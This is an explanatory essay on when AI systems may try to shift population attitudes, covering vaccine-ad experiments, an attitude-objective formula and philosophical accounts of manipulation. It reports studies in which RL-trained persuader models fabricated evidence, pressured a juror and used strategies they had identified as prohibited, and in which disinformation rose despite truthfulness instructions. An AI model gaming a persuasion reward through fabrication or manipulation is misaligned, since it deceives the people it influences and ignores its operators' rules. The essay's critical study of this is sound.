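# When may an AI system try to change what a population thinks? Legitimate persuasion, manipulation and attitude objectives

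## What does it mean to optimise a population's attitude?

Governments, companies, political parties and charities spend large sums trying to change what populations think, and they track their progress with surveys. A population attitude is what a group of people believes, favours or trusts, summarised as an average or percentage, such as the share of adults who call a vaccine safe. An attitude objective is an instruction or reward that makes an AI system's success depend on such a figure. The system might raise the figure by rational persuasion, which means giving people reasons and evidence that they can examine and reject, or by manipulation, which is roughly influence that impairs or sidesteps a person's judgement.

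Four human practices already influence what large numbers of people think. Public-health messaging promotes beliefs and habits that a health authority considers good for people. Nudging changes how a choice is set up, for instance by making one option the default, without removing any option or making it much harder or more expensive to choose. Political campaigning tries to win votes and support for a candidate, party or policy. Engagement-driven recommendation ranks posts and videos by predicted clicks, viewing time or replies, and may also change people's views.

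### Beliefs, attitudes and behaviour

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) defines believing something as, roughly, taking it to be the case. Psychologists tend to treat belief as a matter of degree. In *The Psychology of Attitudes, Motivation, and Persuasion*, Albarracín, Sunderrajan and colleagues (2021) define it as a person's subjective probability that an object has some attribute or is related in some way to another thing. For example, someone might be 80% confident that a vaccine prevents severe illness.

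An attitude is a tendency to evaluate a particular thing with some degree of favour or disfavour. This standard definition comes from the psychologists Alice Eagly and Shelly Chaiken, and *Attitudes* (Albarracin, Zanna and colleagues, 2021) adopts it. Behaviour is what people overtly do. The line between belief and attitude is blurry, and pollsters freely mix the two in their figures. The distinction matters here because outsiders can check at least some beliefs against the facts, while most political or aesthetic preferences can't be checked this way.

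A survey turns either one into a number by offering fixed responses and giving each a value. In the vaccine surveys used as the main example below, "very safe" and "somewhat safe" count as 1, and "barely safe", "not safe" and "I don't know" count as 0, so the average is the share of positive answers. Other researchers use finer scales. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), participants answered three questions about a political issue on a scale from 0 to 100, talked to an AI model or read an AI-written message, and then answered the same questions again.

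### The optimisation loop

The example comes from the first year of COVID-19 vaccination. Athey, Grabarz and colleagues (2023), in *Digital public health interventions at scale*, pooled 819 randomised experiments that tested the advertising of 174 public-health organisations on Facebook and Instagram. The advertisements cost $39.4 million and reached 2.1 billion people. (One of the four authors worked at Meta, which owns both platforms.) The organisations, rather than an AI system, decided what to run, but the campaigns contain every part of the loop that an AI system would go through:

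1. Choose a survey question. The platform proposed standard questions and normally let each campaign ask at most three.
2. Measure the baseline. On average, 55.7% of answers were positive.
3. Show messages to random groups. Just before a user was due to see an advertisement, a random draw determined whether the platform sent it or held it back. The users who missed out formed the control group.
4. Compare the answers. Meta polled a sample from both groups, and analysts weighted the responses by age and gender before taking the difference.
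5. Keep what scores best. Organisations started, stopped and changed campaigns on the strength of these results.
6. Repeat with new messages.

Each experiment compared a campaign with no campaign, so choosing between rival messages meant comparing successive campaigns. An automated system could test many variants at the same time.

Across all the experiments, the share of positive answers rose by 0.55 percentage points, or five to six more positive answers per thousand people. The seven outcomes changed by very different amounts.

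| Outcome | What the question asked | Positive at baseline | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Whether people know where to get a vaccine locally | 57.5% | 1.23 |
| Social norms | Whether people whose opinion they value would approve | 55.6% | 0.81 |
| Safety | How safe a vaccine is for people like them | 50.1% | 0.62 |
| Effectiveness | How well vaccination prevents COVID-19 | 50.5% | 0.45 (not significant) |
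| Importance | How much a vaccine matters for stopping the spread | 67.2% | 0.43 |
| Trustworthy source | Whether the advertiser is a reliable source on vaccines | 36.5% | 0.12 (not significant) |
| Willingness | How likely they are to get vaccinated | 51.7% | 0.10 (not significant) |

Knowledge changed most. Willingness, the question closest to actually getting vaccinated, showed no statistically significant average effect. An effect is still possible, because only 40 experiments measured willingness and the margin of error includes a gain as large as the overall average. Later campaigns in Mexico, which used the same Meta survey tool, also had uneven results. *Digital Health Communication and Vaccine Confidence in Mexico* reports that the perceived importance of vaccination rose by 1.4 to 3.2 points in three of four campaigns, while worries about side effects did not change significantly.

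### The objective as a formula

What the loop searches for fits on one line:

$$m^{*} = \arg\max_{m \in M} \; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} Y_i(m)$$

- *m* is a message, or a whole campaign of messages, and *M* is the set of everything the system is able to send.
- *N* is the number of people in the population, and *i* picks out one of them.
- *Yᵢ(m)* is the answer that person *i* would give after receiving *m*. In the vaccine surveys it is 1 or 0.
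- The sum divided by *N* is the average answer, which is the population attitude as measured.
- "arg max" means "the choice that makes the following quantity largest", and *m\** is that choice.

Nobody can observe the same person both with and without the message, so the loop needs to compare the average scores of randomly assigned groups. A message's gain is the average score of the group that received it minus the control group's average. The control average is the same for every message, so the message with the largest gain also has the highest average score.

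Athey and colleagues multiplied the gain of 0.0055 by the 2.1 billion people reached, which gives about 11.6 million people influenced. Dividing the advertising bill by that number gives $3.41 per person. "Influenced" here means only that a self-reported belief crossed into the positive category. The count is also net, so if an advertisement put one person off and won another over, the two cancel out.

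The objective depends on how answers are coded. Moving someone from "barely safe" to "somewhat safe" earns a full point, the same as converting a firm sceptic into an enthusiast, while moving someone from "somewhat safe" to "very safe" earns nothing. A system that maximises this score will therefore concentrate on people just below "somewhat safe". The formula also has no term for whether a message is true or how it influences the reader. Such considerations must be added as restrictions on *M* or as extra terms in the score.

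In practice, the human version of the loop is a weak optimiser. The average experiment collected 1,861 answers, enough to reliably detect an effect of about six percentage points, but the true average effect was a tenth of that. Only 99 of the 819 experiments were statistically significant at the 10% level, when chance alone would produce about 82. Athey and colleagues estimate that if organisations had expanded every campaign that passed the stricter 5% test on the importance question, about three-quarters of those campaigns would have been false positives.

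### Answer, attitude and act

The surveys recorded answers. The answers were meant as evidence of attitudes, and the campaigns ultimately wanted an act, vaccination. Either link can fail.

Start with the answer and the attitude. People do not always have a stored opinion for a pollster to retrieve. As Albarracin and colleagues explain in *Attitudes*, they often form a judgement on the spot from whatever information is salient at that moment. Meta polled users within about two days of the advertisement, so a positive answer might reflect a lasting change of mind or an impression that faded by the weekend, and both add the same amount to the score. (There are also ways to raise a score without changing minds at all.)

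The link from attitude to act is weaker still. Athey and colleagues could not match advertisements to vaccination records, so they compared US counties. A county with one more percentage point of positive answers tended to have about 0.6 points more vaccination, so a cost of $3.41 per positive answer implies $5.68 per vaccination. They caution that a difference between counties at one moment need not equal the change that follows when an advertisement shifts someone's answer, and that the estimate fails if the effect is short-lived or if people close to getting vaccinated face other barriers. The estimate also depends heavily on which survey question stands in for vaccination. In the study's supplementary calculations, the estimated cost per vaccination is $4.73 using the importance question and $77.91 using the willingness question.

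In general research on attitudes, Albarracín and colleagues cite an average correlation of 0.52 between attitudes and behaviour. That is fairly strong, but like the county comparison, it cannot by itself show what people will do after a campaign changes what they think.

Trials that measured behaviour directly found small or no detectable effects. In *Persuasive COVID-19 vaccination campaigns on Facebook and nationwide vaccination coverage*, persuasive posts from UNICEF had no detectable influence on vaccination coverage in Ukraine, India or Pakistan. Those trials took place in early 2022, when many willing people had already been vaccinated, so the remaining audience was probably hard to persuade. In Nigeria, *Randomised experimental evaluation of a social media campaign to promote COVID-19 vaccination* found less vaccine hesitancy in one experiment, but the rise in vaccination in a second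 was not statistically significant. *Effects of a large-scale social media advertising campaign on holiday travel* used phone location data to test videos in which doctors and nurses urged Americans to stay at home. Distance travelled before the holidays fell by about one percentage point, but the share of people who left home on the holiday itself did not change significantly.

The vaccine survey's willingness question combined "I don't know" and "I already got vaccinated" into a single response, and the coding counted it as 0. A person who went from "very likely" to vaccinated would therefore have lowered the score.

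### Three kinds of aim

A system can be connected to a population's attitudes in three ways, and the same message may serve all of them.

An AI system may aim at the attitude itself. For example, it may be rewarded for raising the share of people who call the vaccine safe, a case the formula above describes exactly. The direction of change is fixed in advance, and evidence that the vaccine is unsafe is only an obstacle to the objective.

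A system may aim at accurate knowledge, in which case its score counts answers that match the best available evidence. For a safe vaccine, the same message will often serve both this aim and the aim of increasing willingness to be vaccinated. The two aims conflict over unwelcome facts such as a rare side effect, because a message that leads people to underrate the risk raises willingness but lowers accuracy. A system that maximises accuracy also succeeds when a person understands the evidence and still declines the vaccine, which a system that maximises willingness would count as a failure. The "knowledge" outcome in the vaccine experiments does not quite measure accuracy, because it recorded whether people said they knew where to go, without checking whether they were right.

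Many questions have no correct answer, and for these *DeliberationBench* (2026) offers a related benchmark. It compares how people's attitudes change after a conversation with an AI model to how they change in deliberative polls, in which a sample of citizens studies and discusses an issue before giving its opinion. The standard is how opinion moved in the polls, so the model's operator does not choose the direction of change.

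Finally, a system may change attitudes as a by-product of some other goal. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a deployed example. Meta used past advertisements that differed only in their text to train a scoring model to predict which version drew more clicks, then trained a language model to write text that scored well. In a ten-week trial with about 35,000 advertisers, click-through rates were 6.7% higher than with a model trained only to imitate good advertisements. The reward did not measure readers' beliefs or preferences, so it did not register whether the text also changed what they thought of a product or of themselves.

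A by-product can still be objectionable, because changing people can also become a means to the goal. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022) describes a toy world where a person stands on the shortest path and an agent can push them into a river. An ordinary reward-maximiser pushes them and takes the short path. The proposed remedy calculates the agent's reward as if the person had not moved, so the agent gains nothing by pushing and takes the longer path. It can still respond to where the person is. If the person's position stands for a user's preferences, the same distinction separates a recommender that adapts to users' tastes from one that changes those tastes because the changed users click more.

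### What an AI optimiser adds

In the vaccine campaigns, people decided which advertisements to run, and a critic could ask them to defend any particular advertisement. Someone who lets an AI system run the loop chooses the question, the coding and the limits on *M*, but the system finds the tactics by trial and error and may find some that nobody chose.

Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) observed this in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*. Their objective was a listener's final belief minus their initial belief, which is the gain defined earlier for a population of one. Small language models played the prosecutor in historical trials from London's Old Bailey, using a fixed list of evidence. Another model played the juror and reported its probability of conviction after each of three rounds. The researchers then trained the prosecutor models with reinforcement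 learning, which makes highly rewarded outputs more likely, and based the reward almost entirely on the rise in that probability.

The models became much more persuasive with training. Against a sceptical juror who began at 10%, the smaller model's average gain rose from 49 to 86 percentage points. Fabricated claims rose from about one per trial to more than six, although no instruction asked for them. Inventing evidence, misrepresenting it and pressing the juror to "update" were among the tactics most strongly associated with larger shifts in belief. Logical appeals were also associated with larger shifts, and the reward did not distinguish them from the other tactics. As training continued, the models also became worse at recognising fabricated claims as false, so some of the inventions were probably errors rather than lies.

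However, the juror was an AI model, and people may fall for different things. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) also trained models on simulated audiences, but tested one of them on humans, who preferred its product descriptions in 520 of 925 comparisons. What works on a simulated audience can carry over to people, at least in selling electronics. Simulated audiences also remove the bottleneck that held back the vaccine campaigns, because simulated respondents cost little and can be surveyed repeatedly.

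In their election task, a model trained on simulated voters' reactions won about 55% of contests against its untrained version, while the share of its messages flagged as disinformation rose from 5.1% to 6.4%. Disinformation did not rise in every case, and it fell in the same model's social-media posts. Where it did rise, the model had been explicitly instructed to stay truthful. Wei and colleagues found the same problem when they added definitions of the unacceptable strategies to the prompt. The models correctly identified the prohibited strategies in their reasoning traces but still used them in their arguments to the juror.

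## What makes an influence manipulative?

The prosecutor models that Wei and colleagues trained won over the juror with logical arguments, invented evidence and demands to "update". Only some of these tactics look like manipulation, and philosophers do not agree on what sets them apart. Robert Noggle, who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) and revised it in March 2026, separates two questions: which influences are manipulative, and when and why manipulation is wrong. (Noggle is a party to the dispute and defends one of the answers below.)

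Mixing the question of what manipulation is with the question of whether it is wrong causes problems. If manipulation is every influence except rational persuasion and coercion, and manipulation is always wrong, then argument is the only permissible form of non-coercive influence, which few people would accept. If manipulation is instead defined as "wrongful influence", a critic would have to show that a message was wrong before calling it manipulative, so the label could never help to explain what was wrong with it.

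A medical case helps compare the answers. A surgeon wants a patient to agree to an operation that nine in ten patients survive. Some evidence suggests that patients are more likely to agree when they hear "90% survival" than "10% mortality", so the surgeon gives the survival figure to secure consent. Both figures are true, and each follows from the other.

### Bypassing reason and hiding the influence

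Manipulation seems to be the opposite of rational persuasion, so many philosophers define it by what it does to reasoning. In Lawrence Stern's much-copied formula, a manipulator bypasses or subverts another person's rational or moral capacities. Subliminal advertising, as popularly imagined, is the ideal example, because a message too brief to notice would make people buy a drink without any thinking.

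A literal reading of "bypass" excludes tactics such as nagging and guilt trips, because someone who gives in to them still thinks about what to do. A looser reading that counts any non-rational influence includes far too much. Cohen (2025) points out in *An Elusive Concept* that people smile at clerks and dress up for job interviews to make an impression that no argument supports, and this is normally just good manners. Tone of voice is not an argument either, yet it can turn the same sentence into an order or a plea, so the looser reading would make all language manipulative.

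The idea that manipulation subverts a person's reasoning also has a counterexample, which Cohen takes from the philosopher Moti Gorin. Jacques is convinced that his life is worth living only if God exists. His cousin James, who stands to inherit his money, gives him the strongest arguments for atheism he can find, hoping that Jacques will kill himself. Jacques reasons well throughout, but James is clearly manipulating him.

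Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence, meaning influence that people are not aware of and could not easily become aware of. This definition handles framing effects and misdirection well, but plenty of manipulation happens in the open. When a teenager keeps nagging for a new phone, the parent knows exactly what the teenager is doing. Klenk (2024), in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, adds the "roach motel", a subscription so tiresome to cancel that customers give up, often fully aware of what the company is doing to them. Klenk also has a moral worry about the definition. If exposure ends manipulation, the obvious remedy is to train people to spot it, which shifts the burden from the manipulator to the target.

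### Trickery, pressure and mistakes

Another family of accounts treats manipulation as a wider form of deception. A deceiver gives someone a false belief. A manipulator, on this view, may also induce an unfitting emotion, a misplaced desire or too much attention to something irrelevant. The members of the family differ over what counts as faulty:

- Noggle's 1996 version says that a manipulator tries to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the norms that govern them.
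- Anne Barnhill adds that the person falls short in ways that typically, or in the situation at hand, are not in their self-interest.
- Claudia Mills describes a manipulator as someone who knowingly offers bad reasons disguised as good ones.

Shakespeare's Iago is the best case for all three, since he gives Othello false beliefs and makes him jealous without reason. Nagging and emotional blackmail are harder cases, because the target may have no false beliefs or inappropriate feelings.

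Cohen gives counterexamples to the link in both directions. In the first, a shrewd beggar waits until a father is in an expensive chocolate shop with his children, then asks for money. The father, who often gives to charity, decides this is a good moment to set an example. The father acts on his own values, but the beggar has manoeuvred him into it. In the second, a grumpy man who knows the way to the market tells a stranger "No clue!" to avoid a conversation. The stranger now has a false belief, but calling him a victim of manipulation seems odd.

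Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King instead explain manipulation in terms of pressure. In their example, a doctor makes clear that he or she will be upset if a patient refuses a drug. The patient takes it to keep the relationship pleasant, without becoming convinced that it is the best course. The doctor has neither persuaded nor forced the patient, and Faden, Beauchamp and King place manipulation between persuasion and force. But Iago manipulates Othello without pressuring him, so most philosophers who take this approach claim only that pressure is one way to manipulate.

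Defining manipulation as trickery or pressure would cover more cases than either alone, but would not explain why the two belong together. Noggle's 2025 *mistake account* tries to explain this by defining manipulation as influence that works by inducing a mistake. Trickery induces a faulty mental state, while pressure induces *akrasia*, or acting against one's own better judgement. Someone who buys the phone to stop the nagging, while still thinking it a bad idea, makes the second kind of mistake.

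The weak point is the claim that pressure always works through akrasia. Faden, Beauchamp and King's patient might reasonably decide that a good relationship with the doctor is worth taking a drug for. The patient would then be under pressure but making no obvious mistake. The chocolate-shop father is a problem for this version too.

### Not tracking reasons, or not caring about them

The Jacques case suggests that the fault sometimes lies in the manipulator's relation to reasons, even when the target reasons well. Gorin builds a definition on this idea. On his account, as Cohen sets it out, A manipulates B if A deliberately and non-coercively gets B to do something and one of these is true:

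1. A thinks that B lacks sufficient reason to do it.
2. A thinks that B has sufficient reason, but that reason is not what motivates A.
3. B's reason does motivate A, but A deliberately leads B to act on some other reason.
4. A uses a means that does not reliably track reasons, such as a framing effect, a powerful default or mood-setting background music.

James falls under the second condition because he cares about the inheritance, not about whether atheism is true. The fourth condition is the most vulnerable, since a friendly pat on a discouraged colleague's shoulder does not track reasons either, yet it hardly seems manipulative. Cohen also objects that the definition does not settle which condition to apply. David might give Dina an honest reason to go to a party while privately hoping that she will bring a friend. His hope hardly matters if she asked him whether to go, but it makes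 his advice look manipulative if he approached her knowing that she is attracted to him. Readers tell these cases apart using a sense of manipulation that they already have.

In Massimo Renzo's version, a manipulator intentionally interferes with someone's efforts to respond to reasons, so that the person either does the wrong thing or does the right thing for the wrong reason. The second possibility means that a campaign with a good cause could manipulate people even if it leads them to the choice that is best for them. It remains unclear whether the reasons that count are the ones that actually apply to a person or the ones the person recognises.

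Michael Klenk argues that manipulation does not require an intention to mislead. He defines it as influence that aims at some effect through a method that was not chosen to reveal reasons to the target. Klenk first called this carelessness but now prefers "indifference", because manipulators often plan carefully and are indifferent only to whether the target sees good reasons. His best example is automated A/B testing, in which software shows different versions of a web page to different visitors and adopts the version that performs best. That version may contain a deceptive design that nobody intended. Klenk's account covers this case, which trickery accounts have trouble explaining.

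Klenk concedes that the account needs a fuller description of what "revealing reasons" involves, and that it might imply that all generative AI is manipulative. It also seems to imply that the job applicant's choice of suit is manipulative, since the applicant picks it for its effect and not to show the interviewer any reasons.

### Doing without a definition

Cohen concludes that manipulation can't be defined by a set of necessary and sufficient conditions. In his 2025 book, he compares it to operating a person like a machine, which he calls "mechanification". The comparison is more apt when, for example, an influence gets inside the target's head, exploits psychological weaknesses, lacks transparency, has unwanted effects or departs from what people expect in the situation. No single feature is essential, and most come in degrees, so influences range from less to more manipulative with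 no sharp boundary.

Counterexamples to a theory that gives no strict conditions are hard to find, but such a theory is also hard to use in practice. Someone writing a rule for an AI system needs a boundary, and Cohen's theory explains why ordinary usage won't supply one. As a workaround, Barnhill has suggested identifying the particular feature that bothers people when they call an influence manipulative, then asking whether influence of that sort is objectionable.

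What makes an influence manipulative is still an open question. Noggle and Cohen published their books within months of each other, and *Manipulation*, by De Marco and Davies, reports that the *Journal of Practical Ethics* planned a debate between Noggle and Cohen for September 2026 and an issue of commentaries by four other authors for March 2027.

### How the accounts judge the surgeon

Gorin gives framing effects as an example of manipulation, and they are standard cases for the hidden-influence view. The other verdicts below follow from the definitions.

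| Account | Does the surgeon manipulate the patient? | What could change the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Bypassing reason (Stern) | Yes on the loose reading; no on the literal one, since the patient still deliberates | Which reading one adopts |
| Hidden influence (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum) | Yes, if the patient does not realise that the wording matters | Explaining the effect of the wording |
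| Trickery (Noggle, 1996) | Yes, if the surgeon is trying to distort the patient's view of the risk | Trying to correct an exaggerated fear |
| Trickery (Barnhill) | Probably not, if the operation is in the patient's interest | An unnecessary operation |
| Trickery (Mills) | Doubtful, because a high survival rate is a good reason | Knowing that the overall case for surgery is weak |
| Pressure (Faden, Beauchamp and King) | No | Showing irritation at a refusal |
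| Tracking reasons (Gorin) | Yes, even if surgery is the best choice | Choosing a means that does track reasons |
| Tracking reasons (Renzo) | Yes, if the surgeon means the wording to do the work that the risk itself should do | Leaving the decision to the patient's view of the risk |
| Indifference (Klenk) | Yes, because the surgeon chose the wording for its effect | Choosing it because patients understand it better |
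| Mistake (Noggle, 2025) | Yes, if the wording works by inducing a mistake | A patient who weighs the risk correctly |
| No strict definition (Cohen) | To a degree | More or fewer of the typical features |

The accounts differ most when the surgeon means well. Suppose that "10% mortality" frightens patients so much that they refuse operations they badly need, and the surgeon gives the survival figure to offset the fear. Noggle's test is whether the speaker is trying to improve or degrade the other person's decision-making, and the surgeon is trying to improve it. On Gorin's account the surgeon still manipulates, because a framing effect would push patients towards surgery whether or not they needed it. Noggle is judging the state in which the surgeon hopes to leave the patient, while Gorin is judging the method of getting there.

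Stating both figures would remove some of the disagreement, although the surgeon must still say one of them first. (How much that excuses is part of the debate about nudges.)

### When and why manipulation is wrong

Even if the surgeon manipulates the patient, that isn't necessarily wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy tests the possible positions using the example of an interrogator who could manipulate a captured terrorist into revealing where a bomb is.

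If manipulation is *always wrong*, the interrogator must not do it, whatever the number of deaths. Few philosophers accept this.

On a more moderate view, manipulation is *pro tanto* wrong, meaning that it always counts against an act but can be outweighed. The lives at stake justify the interrogator's manipulation, but the interrogator should still use an honest method if one would work.

Or manipulation may be *wrong only by presumption*, which philosophers call *prima facie* wrong. Some situations cancel the presumption, leaving no wrong to outweigh. Playing on an audience's emotions in a theatre and feinting in a sports match seem to be examples. Marcia Baron combines this view with the moderate position, holding that where the presumption remains, other considerations can outweigh the wrong.

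These differences affect what the surgeon should do. If manipulation always counts against an act, a surgeon who saves a life through clever wording still had a reason to look for a better way, such as explaining both figures. A surgeon who relies on the presumption view would have to show that a consent conversation is like a theatre or a football pitch, which is hard because the conversation is meant to let the patient decide.

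Harm is only part of why manipulation is wrong. Manipulators often exploit their targets, and manipulative politics can damage democratic institutions, but manipulation sometimes benefits the target and still seems objectionable. Klenk (2025), in *The Ethics of Generative AI*, makes this point about AI systems that promote healthier behaviour or better learning. Such systems may pursue good goals by means that bypass reasoning or consent.

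Many writers therefore appeal to autonomy, roughly a person's ability to govern their own life. A common view in medical ethics, for example, is that manipulation undermines the validity of a patient's consent. The autonomy explanation has more trouble with cases where manipulation supports someone's own decision. A woman who has decided to leave an abusive partner may be tempted to go back, and a friend may manipulate her into sticking to her plan. The friend seems to be protecting her autonomy, yet honest help would have been better. A defender of the explanation can reply that the friend briefly undermined her autonomy but strengthened it in the long run.

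Sarah Buss makes the more fundamental objection that manipulated people still make their own choices, and that autonomous people would not reject every manipulative influence, since such influences are common in courtship. Her critics answer that false beliefs make it harder for people to achieve their chosen ends, which can properly be called a loss of autonomy. The surgeon's patient seems to be in that position if the wording leads her to misjudge the risk she is accepting.

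Renzo's Kantian explanation is that the manipulator uses the target's reasoning as a tool for the manipulator's own ends, whether or not the target can still choose. This applies to benevolent manipulation too, because the manipulator still decides for the target which end to pursue. Cohen (2025), in *Manipulation and Respect for Persons*, denies that manipulation necessarily disrespects people.

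Sophie Gibert argues that manipulation is never wrong simply because it is manipulation. In her view, wrongful manipulation is wrong because it infringes some independent right. Some of her counterexamples to the usual view come from legal advocacy, negotiation and games, but *Manipulation in Work and Play* objects that people dispute whether manipulative tactics are moral in these activities.

Cohen goes furthest, arguing in *How to Think about the Basic Moral Status of Manipulation* that manipulation is "not even typically bad". He first argues that manipulation as such is not even *pro tanto* wrong, because each feature that might make it wrong, such as deception, exploitation or disrespect for autonomy, is absent from some cases. He then argues that manipulation is a "social lubricant" that helps people cooperate and get past awkwardness where argument would fail or backfire, and that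 something so important to a good human life cannot be bad at its core.

Noggle replies in the encyclopedia that this conclusion depends on using the word "manipulation" very broadly. Cohen, for example, calls it manipulation when someone uses non-rational means to calm another person's insecurities. A scientist may find such a neutral term useful, but in ordinary conversation people usually call something manipulation partly to criticise it. A neutral definition also leaves open what makes the wrongful cases wrong.

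The reply is persuasive, but it does not show that Cohen's usage is wrong. For attitude objectives, Cohen's examples matter more than the label. The best of them involve people making their dealings with one another easier, and it is not obvious that an advertiser or a government trying to shift a survey figure provides a comparable benefit.

### Can a system without intentions manipulate?

Suppose a hospital uses software instead of the surgeon's judgement to word a consent form. The software tries many versions, keeps whichever gets the most signatures and settles on the phrase "90% survival". Nobody at the hospital chose the phrase or knows why it works.

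Several of the accounts above require an intention. Noggle's manipulator is trying to lead someone astray, Renzo's interferes intentionally and Gorin's acts deliberately. If the software has no intentions, it does not manipulate anyone on these accounts. The hospital may not either, since it wanted signatures and did not set out to distort anybody's judgement. In that case, nobody manipulates the thousands of patients who receive the software's messages, even though the same words could make the surgeon a manipulator.

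Whether AI systems lack intentions is a separate question. It is easiest to argue that they do when a system finds its strategies by trial and error. The models in Wei and colleagues' study used strategies that the models themselves had identified as prohibited. This looks more like a deliberate choice, but it does not prove that the models have intentions in the sense these philosophers mean.

One response is to require less of the people involved. Baron thinks it is enough to aim at getting someone to do something while being reckless about the method, and that manipulators need not be aware of what they are doing. On this view, the hospital manipulates its patients if it told the software to maximise signatures and took no care over how. This keeps responsibility with people who can answer for it. But a hospital might test its software thoroughly and still miss a tactic. Nobody would then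 have been reckless, but the effect on patients would be the same.

Jongepier and Klenk describe two other options in *The Philosophy of Online Manipulation*. Jessica Pepp and colleagues suggest that people might talk as if machines manipulate, even if machines do not literally do so. Massimiliano Cappuccio and colleagues treat the manipulation that comes from maximising engagement as an emergent phenomenon, similar to collective action, that no individual's intentions explain.

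Klenk's indifference account applies more directly. Under it, whether an influence is manipulative depends on whether it has a goal and why the system uses that particular method. Both criteria make sense for software. A goal can be a function, as when a video site offers the next video to keep people watching. The consent software selected "90% survival" because it produced signatures, and showing patients reasons played no part in the selection, so by this standard the software works manipulatively. In 2024 Klenk described generative models tuned for influence as a future possibility, but Meta has since used an advertisement writer trained on clicks.

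An uncomfortable consequence of the indifference account is that even a clear diagram of the risks could seem manipulative. If the software had found that such a diagram produced the most signatures, it would have chosen the diagram for the same reason. It could help to compare, as Klenk suggests, the method the system used with the one it would have used if its aim had been to reveal reasons, and to treat any discrepancy as a sign of indifference. The diagram might well pass. But the test then depends partly on the message's content, and somebody has to decide what an honest system would have produced.

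Mechanism-based accounts classify an influence by how it works, regardless of motive. A supporter of the hidden-influence view, for instance, could ignore intention and consider only how the form affects patients. The survival wording would then be manipulative if it works through a framing effect that patients don't notice, and the diagram would not be if it works by informing them. The old counterexamples, including open nagging and harmless unconscious influences, remain a problem for these accounts. Applying them also requires knowing more than the text. Klenk's example is the sentence "you promised to give it to me!", which can be part of a guilt trip or an innocent conversation.

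Cohen's approach gives a less definite answer. An intention to operate the other person like a machine is only one typical feature of manipulation, so software that lacks it is a less typical manipulator but may still be manipulative.

These disagreements matter for attitude objectives because the formula for such an objective has no term for how a message works. On Klenk's account, a system that maximises the formula alone is indifferent in his sense before it sends any message, so the objective itself needs to change. On a mechanism account, the developer could keep the objective and screen the messages, if someone can tell how each one works. If manipulation requires intent, the developer needs neither step to avoid the charge of manipulation, though patients and voters may still have good reason to want both.

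## What changes when the target is a whole population?

The surgeon speaks to one patient, who can ask questions and refuse. Most theories of manipulation start from a pair like this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, for example, introduces the subject with Irving, who wants Tonya to do X and might charm, nag or frighten her into it. A system with an attitude objective has no single target like Tonya, and its score depends on how many people change their answers, regardless of who they are.

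*Algorithms, Manipulation, and Democracy* (Christiano, 2022) adapts the concept of manipulation to cases where the target is a population. On this account, a manipulator knowingly exploits a flaw in someone's reasoning, such as a false premise or an overpowering fear, to get a result the person would otherwise have rejected. The manipulation is "objective" when someone directs it impersonally at many people, expects it to work on only a fraction of them, and cannot fairly blame them for being vulnerable.

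### Small effects can decide an election

Suppose a million people vote and, left alone, would elect party A by 50.4% to 49.6%, a lead of 8,000 votes. A campaign then moves 0.55% of voters from A to B, a figure taken from the average shift in the vaccine surveys. A loses 5,500 votes and B gains them, so the margin moves by 11,000 votes, or 1.1 percentage points, and B wins by 50.15% to 49.85%.

Each voter who switches from A to B changes the margin by two votes, so any shift larger than half of A's lead reverses the result. Keeping an A supporter at home changes the margin by only one vote. If those 5,500 people had abstained, A would still have won by 2,500 votes.

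People's votes may be much harder to change than their answers about vaccines, and in a 60–40 race the same campaign would not change the winner. The example shows only that a small shift can decide a close contest.

In *Social Media, Emergent Manipulation, and Political Legitimacy*, Pham, Rubel and Castro (2022) call this kind of influence "stochastic manipulation" when it disregards people's reasons. It reaches many people in the expectation of changing only a few, which is enough. Their main case is the 2010 election in Trinidad and Tobago, where the consultancy Cambridge Analytica worked for a party that drew most of its support from Indo-Caribbean voters. A protest movement called "Do So!" had started when a pensioner refused to let the prime minister walk across his property. The firm amplified the movement with graffiti that appeared to come from young people, hoping to make them apathetic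 about voting. It expected young Afro-Caribbeans to stay at home and young Indo-Caribbeans to vote anyway because their parents told them to.

In a sales presentation, the firm's chief executive, Alexander Nix, claimed a 40% difference in youth turnout and a swing of about 6%. He had a commercial reason to exaggerate, and Pham and colleagues say it is unclear whether such tactics work at all. Nix later denied any voter suppression and described the campaign as a protest against corruption.

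Effects can also add up across messages. *Manipulation in Politics* (Noggle 2021) describes the economist John Kenneth Galbraith's worry that constant advertising makes people value private consumption over public goods. No single advertisement does this, so testing advertisements one at a time would probably miss the effect.

### What can stand in for consent?

Nobody could have asked each of the 2.1 billion people whom the vaccine advertisements reached for consent, as a surgeon asks a patient before an operation. Even if somebody could, people who refused the message would still be subject to its collective result. In the example above, 994,500 voters did not switch, and some of them may never have seen the campaign, but all of them get B's government.

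One substitute for individual consent is public authorisation. A parliament can fund a health campaign, set its aims in law, question the minister about it and cancel it the following year. Opponents get a say but not the veto that individual consent would give them. This suits a national ministry better than a company whose AI system talks to people in a hundred countries, because it is hard to say which public could authorise the company.

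Another substitute is the publicity condition, which requires that an influence could be openly described and defended to the people it is used on. The idea goes back to Immanuel Kant's *Perpetual Peace* (1795). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Publicity* (2005), Kant held that an action affecting other people's rights is wrong if its maxim, the principle behind it, is incompatible with publicity. One of his examples is a large state that plans to absorb a small neighbour whose land divides its territory. If the large state announced the principle it was acting on, small states would unite against it and other powers would fight over the neighbour. The plan depends on secrecy, which Kant takes as a sign that it is unjust.

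Kant's test is hypothetical, so it does not require anyone to publish anything. A maxim that fails the test is wrong, but one that passes may still be wrong for other reasons. A despot with enough power, for example, could announce almost any plan without endangering it.

A later version, described in Hooker's *Publicity in morality* (2010), is stricter. It requires moral rules to be suitable for public acknowledgement and acceptance, so that people can teach them and use them to justify their behaviour to others. Philosophers now mostly associate this idea with John Rawls, who traced it through Kurt Baier to Kant, and other writers have since applied it to nudges. The despot's plan fails this version because the despot can announce it but cannot justify it to its victims.

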